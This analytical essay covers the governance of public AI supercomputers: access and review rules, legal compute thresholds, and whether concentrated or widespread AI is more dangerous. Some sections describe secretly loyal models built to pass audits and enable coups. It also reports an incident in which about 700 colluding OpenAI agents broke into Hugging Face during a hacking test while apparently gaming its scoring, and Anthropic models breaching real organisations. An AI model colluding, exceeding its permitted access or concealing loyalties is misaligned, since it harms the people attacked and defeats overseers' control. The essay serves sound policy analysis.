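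EUROPA, the consortium that won the EU's competition to build a large open model, will be an early test. If its allocation comes to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it will have more compute than Epoch AI's estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The finished gigafactories could supply several times more. Larger machines do not by themselves make a public model dangerous, but they remove one reason to expect it to be weak.

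As AI needs less compute, people can do more with or without a public machine, so the risk that public provision adds could rise or fall. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Once a model with a given capability can run on a home computer, a public machine adds almost nothing to that capability's spread.

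The added risk would change most if private companies stopped releasing strong open models. Alibaba has already released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, Ding and Anderson report, and China's draft export rules could restrict overseas deployment of models that officials judge "world-leading". Misusers could still use copies of older open models, but they would stop getting better ones. Public models could then add risk by surpassing those older models.

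Suppose private companies had stopped releasing open models after Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, and the best public model scored 140 and gained 10 points a year. The public model would become the strongest open model after about 14 months. It might take longer, because public developers such as the EuroLLM team have used answers from private open models to train their own. But it could happen sooner for a single skill. If Tencent and Moonshot keep reducing the offensive abilities of their open models, a public model whose developers did not do the same could lead in hacking while still behind in everything else.

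The case for releasing the weights of public models without much testing depends on better weights already being available. If companies stopped publishing theirs, a government that continued would need to test each model for dangerous biological and cyber abilities before release, and be willing to keep some models closed.

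## Access rules, security and legal duties at public facilities

A government can test its own models before releasing them, but outside researchers and companies train many of the models on public machines. For those models, it relies on rules about who may use the machines, for what purpose, and what users must report. Suppose a virology group applies for 5,000 accelerator-hours to train a model of viral mutations. The model could help people design vaccines or more dangerous viruses. Would anyone handling the application have to consider the second use?

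### One application in Europe

A group at a university in Warsaw can apply for time on the EU's AI factories. EuroHPC JU checks where the applicant's organisation is based. For machines bought before 2020, it lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including Israel, Tunisia and Türkiye. For newer machines, the organisation must be in the EU or a country associated with one of two later EU programmes, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. An American or Chinese virologist employed in Warsaw therefore meets the location rule just as a Polish colleague does.

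Facilities rely heavily on employers to establish applicants' identity. For an earlier AI call, EuroHPC JU (2024) required the lead researcher to have an employment contract that ran for at least three months after the computing time ended. Applicants filled in an online form and attached a project plan.

Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), every proposal gets a technical review and a review by outside experts, who judge its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its implementation. Projects that pass receive computing time in order of arrival. EuroHPC JU says that it wants to support ethical AI, but none of the three criteria covers whether someone else could misuse the result. The virology group might therefore score very well, although a careful reviewer could still raise the danger.

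After approval, the centre that hosts the machine takes over. Staff at HPC Vega, a EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, ask successful applicants for a data protection form and a cryptographic key for logging in. Under the science call, the group has six months to use its computing hours. It must submit a report at the end and acknowledge the machine in its publications.

### The same application in America and Britain

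A group at an American university would apply to the NAIRR pilot. Dahan says that all users, including the lead researcher, must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. They don't need to be American citizens, except for a few resources such as access-restricted federal facilities. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), a government supercomputing centre, will not consider requests from personal email addresses, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*.

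Applicants name everyone on the team, including students, and describe their roles. They must also declare any restrictions on the project's code or data, such as those from export controls, American arms regulations or medical privacy rules. This is the closest thing to a check for danger on the pilot's application form, and a group working only from published viral sequences might have nothing to declare.

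Reviewers consider whether the project fits the pilot's focus areas, is feasible and can start soon, and whether the team is experienced and needs the resources. As in Europe, these criteria do not include misuse. The pilot's website lists each lead researcher with information about the award, so outsiders can at least see what has been approved. The group must submit progress reports, and NAIRR's rule on open results could require it to publish the model.

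Britain has a quicker route for smaller projects. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes awards of up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which must be used within three months. (UKRI is the government's main research funder, and Zenith is a machine in Cambridge.) One member of the delivery team gives each application a "light touch" review and places it in one of three tiers. Officials then use partial randomisation to choose among the best, giving priority to first-time users.

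This is a fair way to share a scarce resource among newcomers. But 10,000 hours is enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model about 300 times, on 100 million tokens each time, or to repeat a training run as large as AlphaFold's about 125 times. The lightest review therefore covers projects with enough computing time to remove a model's safeguards or train a specialised biological model.

British applicants must also follow UKRI's "trusted research" principles, which include checking the background of their collaborators at home and abroad. In another British call, UKRI does not have assessors score the answers on trusted research, but officials could still refuse a project because of them.

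Isambard-AI's grant terms require any necessary ethical approval for building and running the machine, but University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* expressly excludes users' own research projects from that work. The virology group would therefore depend on its own university's ethics committee. Such committees usually concentrate on human participants and animals, and a model trained on genetic sequences may involve neither.

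### Sensitive data and dangerous research

The American pilot has a separate strand, NAIRR Secure, for research on data that need special protection, such as medical records. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead it. The federally funded resources on Dahan's list include a "secure enclave" for statistical analysis of government data. In a typical enclave, researchers can work with the records but not copy them out, and staff check the results before releasing them. Staff might release the average age of a group of patients, but not a table that could identify one of them.

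A secure enclave protects the people described in the data, while controls on dangerous research protect everyone else from what a project produces. These aims can require opposite treatment of the same team. If the only concern were privacy, a group that wants to predict blood poisoning from hospital records would have to work under close supervision, although its model could hardly hurt anyone. A virology group could use an ordinary machine because published viral sequences contain no private information, even though its work might be dangerous.

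A facility could also use an enclave for the virology model. The group would train the model there, and approved scientists would send it questions without holding the weights. NAIRR would have to make an exception to its rule on open results. It would also need virologists to decide which predictions could safely leave the enclave, because staff trained to check whether tables identify patients would not know.

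The NAIRR Operations Center could write such rules. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) makes the centre responsible for "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources", while emphasising openness, reciprocity and transparency. The document also requires a leadership team with experience in cybersecurity and research security. But NSF's suggested measures of success include users served, discoveries, patents and start-ups, and none counts dangerous projects that staff stopped or made safer.

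### Who sees more of a user's work

Public operators know more about a user's intentions than companies that rent out machines, because applicants have to explain what they plan to do. The table compares what each kind of provider normally learns, though practices vary, especially among cloud companies.

| | Public facility | Cloud company renting out machines | AI company answering requests |
|---|---|---|---|
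| Who the user is | A named team and its employer | An account holder with a means of payment | An account holder, sometimes with an identity check |
| What the work is for | A written plan, which reviewers read | Often nothing | Whatever the requests reveal |
| What happens during the work | Size and length of each job, and often access to files | Size and length of each rental, normally without access to files | Every request and answer |
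| What comes out | A final report, and usually publications | Nothing | The answers |

Know-your-customer rules, an idea borrowed from banking, would narrow the difference between public and private providers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the department when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Public facilities already identify their users about as well as this would require. The proposal would add a duty to report worrying projects to an outside body, whereas the reports that public facilities collect are mostly about scientific results.

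Knowing the plan also helps only if somebody compares it with what the user does. BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, forbids any activity outside the approved project, and the university has a policy for investigating how people use its computers. Staff can easily see that a project has used 400 GPU-hours, but to find out whether it used them for vaccine research, they would have to read the code and the data, which takes expertise and time. An AI company that serves its own model can check requests automatically, so it may notice a dangerous conversation that a supercomputing centre would miss.

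Operators of Europe's gigafactories may know less about their users than operators of its AI factories do. A gigafactory's operator must screen the final users even in a part of the site that a hyperscaler runs, but it will probably have to rely on information from the hyperscaler. According to EuroHPC JU, each site's public governance body will regularly monitor the site's types of users and how it screens them, and may "suggest" further measures.

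### Stolen logins in 2020

The checks on applicants fail if someone else uses an approved account. In May 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers in Europe, with at least a dozen targets in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and Spain, according to SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020). The first target was thought to be ARCHER in Edinburgh, which scientists were using for coronavirus research.

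Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* reported that five German systems went offline on 11 May and that more centres reported incidents later that week. One was the Jülich Research Center, which now hosts JUPITER. It shut down three systems, according to Data Center Dynamics. The incidents also affected the Swiss national centre, which later supplied the machine for Apertus.

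The intruders used logins stolen from members of academic institutions to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute. They therefore did not have to get past any reviewers. SiliconANGLE traced the stolen logins to compromised networks at universities in China and Poland. Academics often have accounts at several centres, so one careless university can expose machines in other countries.

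Small teams had to deal with the attack. James Davenport was the lead academic for the University of Bath's supercomputer. His timeline of 11 and 12 May in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* records that a warning from a national working group came through the machine's manager, who was on paternity leave.

Centres have since tightened their logins. RWTH Aachen University's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (2023), a post about multi-factor authentication, mentions the 2020 shutdowns. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen key alone is not enough to log in. A thief who controls the user's own computer may still be able to take over a session.

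Cryptocurrency mining is also fairly easy to notice, because it keeps processors busy with work unrelated to any project. But fine-tuning an open model would look like ordinary research, and at about 33 accelerator-hours, it would use less than 0.1% of a 50,000-hour grant.

### Foreign and military users

Governments worry about foreign users partly because civilian projects can also have military uses, but their rules at public facilities are stricter about foreign links than about military purposes. At the EU's gigafactories, the operator will presumably be the first to judge whether a foreign customer raises concerns that require official approval, and it could lose the customer if it decides that approval is needed.

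The access rules do not exclude military work. The gigafactories are meant to support dual-use projects, though they do not have to handle classified information. UKRI lists defence among the eight industrial sectors it particularly wants applications from. A British group could therefore win computing time for a defence project, while even a group studying crops might have to explain why it has a partner at a foreign military university.

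This makes sense if the purpose is to stop a rival state from benefiting, but it offers little protection against a domestic researcher who publishes something dangerous. It also does not restrict the use of published models. The Chinese military researchers who allegedly used Meta's did not have to apply for access.

### Which legal duties reach public models

The EU AI Act applies to public bodies as well as companies, and to models that developers give away. A general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as a systemic risk if it judges the model equally capable.

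California's law on frontier developers applies above 10^26 training operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework, so a publicly funded laboratory with less revenue would not have to, even if it trained a very large model.

The table applies the two compute thresholds to public models and grants, leaving aside the laws' other conditions.

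| Model or grant | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The virology group's 5,000 hours | 6.3 × 10^21 | No | No |
| An ordinary grant of 50,000 hours | 6.3 × 10^22 | No | No |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | No | No |
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.4 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Apertus-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| EUROPA, if one run used the whole estimated prize | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
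| European Future AI Initiative, if one run used a year's proposed hours | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

EUROPA could therefore become the first of these public models to face the EU's stricter duties. Its developers might avoid them by spending part of their computing time on experiments that don't count towards the final model, or by persuading the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

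The Act places lighter duties on general-purpose models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It exempts models that exist solely for scientific research and development, and most research before a model reaches the market. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and details of its design, don't have to write technical documentation for regulators and other companies. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption ends if the model poses a systemic risk, so EUROPA could lose it.

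It is less clear whether a university that releases a model for free is putting it on the market, because the Act refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supplier charges nothing. A model that start-ups build products on looks more commercial than one that accompanies a scientific paper. A cautious university would follow the rules anyway, as the Apertus developers tried to do.

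The EU AI Act hardly affects small projects. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested 10^23 FLOP as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, and an ordinary compute grant provides less than that. The guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for Apertus-70B. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 50,000 times less.

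The virology group would have no duties under either threshold, and its model is too specialised to be general-purpose. The centre that supplied its computing hours would have no duties either, because both laws put them on the developer.

### What rules can do before and after release

The rules work best on identifiable institutions that want to keep their funding. A facility can refuse a project, stop it halfway or exclude its members from future calls. University of Bristol's *Access Terms* bind the user's institution as well as the user, so Bristol can still hold the institution responsible if a student leaves the country. A developer such as EUROPA can hardly train a large model on public machines without officials knowing, and the Commission could demand its safety tests before the model is published.

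GovAI's idea of extra review for large grants would catch an attempt to build a frontier model but miss small projects such as the virology group's, which needs a tenth of an ordinary grant. Funders could instead ask every applicant whether the project would train a model on data about dangerous pathogens, and send the few who said yes to a specialist. An applicant who lied would be in breach of the terms and might lose the computing time. Answering the question would add perhaps a paragraph to a three-page American proposal.

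The specialist would also have to decide whether the group may publish the weights, because publication cannot be undone. The AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the order would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The duty to report serious incidents is also less effective once the weights are public, because a developer may never learn what someone did with a private copy. Regulators can still fine the developer, and police can still arrest a person who uses the model in a crime.

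## Whether few or many holders of advanced AI is the greater danger

Rules at public facilities can make it harder to build a dangerous model, but they cannot recall one that has spread. This would be a good reason to keep advanced AI in few hands if its holders could be trusted, but some people in AI safety doubt that they can be. They fear that a small group with sole control of very capable AI could seize permanent control of a country, a danger they rank with an engineered pandemic. For them, the harm from concentration goes far beyond high prices and weak competition.

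### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The leaders of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and it would pass an army's tests and later turn on the army. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than any opponent.

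To block these routes, they propose that AI companies enforce rules against such uses, even on their own executives, and let auditors look for secret loyalties. Companies would also share their strongest systems with several parties, and governments would buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies this worry to a plan to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Its best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad". A single project could hold back its best systems, which competing companies have to sell to keep up. There would be no rival engineers to expose a secret loyalty in those systems. The project would also become closely tied to the US government, because a president can work much more closely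 with one project than with five.

Good design could help, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But Forethought points out that a powerful project could abandon such arrangements, since they would be a matter of policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell to survive.

If several projects continued but one pulled far ahead, the essay suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year, so a tenfold gap is about 11 months of progress. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months on most measures. While the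 gap stays that short, a public model adds little protection against a company that keeps its capabilities to itself.

Forethought acknowledges that these questions are very uncertain. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10%. A reader who thought the chance was 50% could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single careful project.

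### Why a few accountable holders might be safer

The argument for fewer holders is that a government can inspect five companies more thoroughly than fifty and has fewer sites to protect. Forethought accepts part of this but notes that some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so one enormous project could be as exposed as several smaller ones. It would also attract more determined thieves. Forethought therefore expects a merger to improve security more against ordinary criminals than against China.

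Having few builders matters most if they need to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop the means to do this. It says companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* explains that every week a company waits, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers.

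In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek a global agreement. His main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns the plan into principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Officials could also stop a company from training a model that failed safety standards.

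These powers would create a new concentration of control. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Keeping the number of holders small for decades would require still more power. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation required treaties, inspectors and even military confrontation, although governments could control a physical material, uranium.

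### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

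Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His forecast is one executive's judgement, but the OpenAI breach shows that a rich company with safety staff can fail to contain its own systems. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

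Someone who wants few holders can draw the opposite lesson. If OpenAI cannot keep its agents inside a test, twenty more laboratories with similar agents will probably have more escapes, and some will have weaker security. Public centres can be breached too, as the stolen logins of 2020 showed. I find no flaw in that reasoning, but it applies only to laboratories whose agents are good enough at hacking to do harm, and no state-funded model is close to that level.

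The response to the breach is better evidence for spreading AI. Hugging Face defended itself with the open model GLM-5.2 and disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Without open models, Hugging Face would have depended on a company with closed models for help. But GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so the episode supports wide access to good models more than release of the best ones.

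### How the two dangers change with the number of holders

A simple model shows how people could accept the same reasoning and still disagree about the right number of holders. Suppose a single holder of the most advanced AI would have a 10% chance of seizing power, and that this chance falls in proportion as comparable rivals appear. Suppose also that each holder independently adds a small chance of a catastrophic accident or misuse. The 10% figure is invented.

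| Holders | Seizure of power | Accident or misuse, at 0.1% per holder | Sum | Accident or misuse, at 1% per holder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 1% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 3% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 63.5% |

If each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing the accident, the total risk is lowest with ten holders, and if the chance is 1%, it is lowest with three. These figures treat the accident and permanent dictatorship as equally bad, which is a value judgement. Someone who considers the dictatorship four times as bad would want twice as many holders.

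The model's weakest assumption is that all holders are equally strong. A public laboratory two years behind could hardly stop the leader from seizing power, because that depends on relative strength. Its AI might still help someone make a pathogen, which doesn't become harder when the leader's AI improves. Unless an equally capable AI is already freely available, a lagging laboratory can therefore increase the danger of misuse without reducing the danger of a coup.

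### What a public builder would do to a pacing agreement

Mynavi News reports that Amodei's principles would cover companies at or near the frontier, so most public projects would fall outside them. A public laboratory that caught up would be one more party to inspect and trust. If each party independently had a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 77% with five parties and 74% with six.

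A public laboratory might keep an agreement to delay more reliably than a company, because it would not lose revenue by waiting. It would also have fewer trade secrets to hide from inspectors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A public laboratory's engineers could also tell officials whether a company's reasons for delay or haste made technical sense. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law. A public participant could help show that such an agreement was about safety.

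But governments race too. The European Commission wants gigafactories so that Europe can catch up, and a laboratory with that mission would find it hard to stop just as it succeeded. China has called the American pacing proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Developers that follow the leaders closely would do less damage to an agreement to slow AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. It puts them six or seven months behind American companies and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, the followers would lose some of that help. Public developers such as the EuroLLM team also learn from stronger models,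 so they would probably slow down too. A public laboratory that made its own frontier discoveries would not, so it would need to join the agreement.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, doubts that governments can limit a dangerous capability to a few holders for long. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which always takes enormous resources to reach, from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Controls on chips can limit how many organisations reach the frontier, but they work badly against a fixed capability, for the same reason that compute thresholds do.

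She proposes that governments treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. The idea resembles the waiting period that Pilz and colleagues described, but Toner's buffer starts as soon as officials can foresee the capability:

length of the buffer = date the capability becomes widely available − date officials can clearly foresee it

If testers see in January that models will soon be able to attack power grids, a company builds such a model in April, and an open equivalent appears in October, the buffer is nine months. Officials who wait for the company's announcement have only six. Better forecasting and delayed open release lengthen the buffer. Toner supports both, and calls the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while "valuable".

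For cybersecurity, she suggests training infrastructure operators, building new AI abilities into defensive software and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, she suggests earlier outbreak detection and vaccines that work against many pathogens, alongside the familiar DNA screening and stockpiles. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies also need to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread will do.

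Public compute could help with the forecasting. Britain's AI Security Institute already has priority on the country's research machines, and similar access could help other testers find out what models can do before criminals do. Public machines could also run defensive tools for organisations that cannot afford them. At the prices the institute estimated in July, a hundred simulated attacks on each of 10,000 small utilities would cost about $1.2 million with DeepSeek V4-Pro, or $85 million with the stronger Opus 4.5. Even the higher figure is modest for a national programme, but repairing what the tests found would probably cost far more, because somebody has to visit each pumping station. In biology, computing can help researchers design vaccines or spot worrying variants, but it cannot supply physical protection such as stockpiled masks.

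Open models are so close behind frontier models in hacking that a government will usually be late if it starts preparing only when a new frontier model appears. Toner accepts that societies could have too little time to adapt if AI advances very quickly. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less hopeful that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

### Whether safety arguments protect the incumbents

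Critics such as Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argue that safety arguments protect the largest AI companies. If the public believes that only a few firms can handle AI safely, those firms can justify excluding everyone else, including public builders. Le Pogam makes the same complaint about Amodei's principles, arguing that rules for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei also read as "a positioning statement".

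Anthropic has a commercial interest. It went public and released two new frontier models in November 2026, the same month Amodei published his principles, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

Some evidence also suggests that the concern is sincere. Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Mynavi News reports that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. He also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules, which would be strange if he were seeking only protection. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha considers the charge of self-interest and rejects it. The employees who signed the July statement work for competing companies,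 and some critics, such as Mowshowitz, think Amodei's measures are too weak.

Neither sincerity nor self-interest settles whether a claim about AI danger is true, but self-interest is a good reason to check the claim independently. Measurements by METR or Britain's AI Security Institute therefore deserve more weight than a company's account of its own caution. Interests matter more when the question is which rule to adopt, because a real danger can be used to justify a rule that mostly burdens competitors. Those who oppose rules have interests too. For example, a start-up that builds on other companies' models benefits when strong models stay cheap and easy to get.

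### Academic access, public laboratories and released weights

Ordinary academic access to public compute adds little to either danger. A typical grant does not create another holder of frontier AI, and it gives someone planning misuse little that they could not get by renting machines. The main exception is specialised biological work, which needs its own review. Academic access also trains people outside the companies who could find a secret loyalty in a model or a flaw in a safety test, though they would also need access to the companies' models.

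The case for a public frontier laboratory depends on who controls it. A laboratory funded by several democracies, with its own board, would be a new centre of power independent of both Washington and the companies. A US federal laboratory would make the government less dependent on companies, but it would also give frontier AI to a president who already commands the army, which is close to the danger Forethought describes. Either laboratory would need to keep its weights secure and join any pacing agreement. I think the case for the multinational laboratory is reasonable on those conditions, but the federal one would also need courts, legislators and outside auditors who could stop its work.

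Releasing frontier weights spreads danger more effectively than power, because a criminal may need only one running copy of a model, while anyone trying to balance a large company needs many thousands. Public supercomputers have only a small fraction of OpenAI's computing power. Publishing a model equal to the best would prevent a company from keeping its abilities secret, but it would also end the adaptation buffer for everything the model could do. Selling the weights to a few competitors, as Forethought suggests, or publishing them after defences are in place would keep part of the benefit at a lower risk.
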